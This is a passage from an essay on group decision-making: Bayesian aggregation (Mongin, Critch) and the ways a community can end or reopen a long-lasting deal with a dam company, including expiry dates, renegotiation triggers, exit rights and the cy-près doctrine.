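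Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, had already examined a deeper problem, whether a group can have one set of probabilities and one set of values, as a rational person would, while always respecting its members' unanimous preferences. He showed that, under certain technical conditions, a group whose members differ in both their probabilities and their values can do this only by adopting one member's preferences as its own. He also showed that, under a stronger unanimity requirement, a group cannot do this at all unless its members share either their probabilities or their values.

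As Mongin later described, some writers responded by giving up the unanimity requirement and others by no longer requiring the group to think like one rational person. Critch's agent respects unanimity, but it doesn't separate facts from values. It acts as if either Nora is right about both the trees and what matters, or Sam is right about both. Every surviving tree then counts in favour of Nora's values as well as her beliefs about the trees. Critch acknowledges that many people would regard this as a mistake.

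A delegate that speaks for a whole community, including people who haven't joined yet, should probably pool its members' forecasts and keep the weights on their values fixed. In the example, this leaves Nora and Sam each 4 or 5 units worse off in the second year, by their own forecasts. A bet between two adults who understand it can still be fine, and members who want to bet on trees can use their own money.

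### Ways to end or reopen a deal

A community can plan for change by writing an expiry date, a trigger for new talks or a right of exit into the deal. Courts can also revise some arrangements that outlive their purpose.

| Method | When things change | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | On a date set at the signing | Both sides may jostle for position before it arrives |
| Renegotiation trigger | When a named event happens | One side may cause the event or deny that it happened |
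| Exit with a share | When dissenters leave | They may escape promises that others still have to keep |
| Revision by a court | When a charitable purpose can no longer work | It is slow, and a judge decides what comes closest to the original aim |

Expiry dates can make a deal possible. Moorhouse gives the example of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be to them. But when a deal is renegotiated, the new terms will reflect how strong each side is by then. A community that had shrunk from 10,000 members to 2,000 might get much worse terms.

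A trigger can be tied to the specific event that would make a deal bad. For example, the company might owe the community more land if a replanted forest is dead after ten years. Triggers should depend on outside facts like this. If the deal reopened whenever the members' median exchange rate rose above 4, the community would in effect have a right to cancel, and the company would offer less.

Letting members leave with a share of the community's property suits a community where only a minority have changed their minds. They could take some of the land, for example, but any promises about that land should go with it. Otherwise all the members could leave, form a new group and escape every deal they had made. Leaving with a share doesn't help with something that can't be divided, such as the licence for a single dam.

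Charities face an extreme version of the problem because their founders can set a purpose that lasts for centuries. If that purpose becomes impossible or impractical, English and American courts can redirect the money to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy-près. Francis Jackson, for example, left money for the campaign against slavery. Slavery had ended by the time a Massachusetts court ruled on the money in 1867, so the court put it towards helping freed slaves.

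Jefferson would have gone much further than the courts, because he thought the living could redirect land that earlier generations had permanently given to churches, hospitals and colleges, even if the gift still served its purpose. The courts' narrower power helps when the world has changed, but is of little use to members whose values have changed. It also doesn't normally cancel a charity's contracts with other people, so the dam company could still hold the community to its promise.

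The terms should fit what each side needs. On the figures above, the dam pays for itself in 5 years, but the promise has to last more than 10 years before the company can offer more than the 2 that the median member needs. A longer promise would get the community a better offer but bind more people who never voted on it. Whatever the length, the company could prevent some suffering every year, and the promise would end if it stopped. Applicants would see the promise before they joined. None of these terms would bring back the canyon. People who join in twenty years may value the last wild canyons more than anyone does now, so members might reasonably ask for more than their own exchange rates require before they let anyone flood it.
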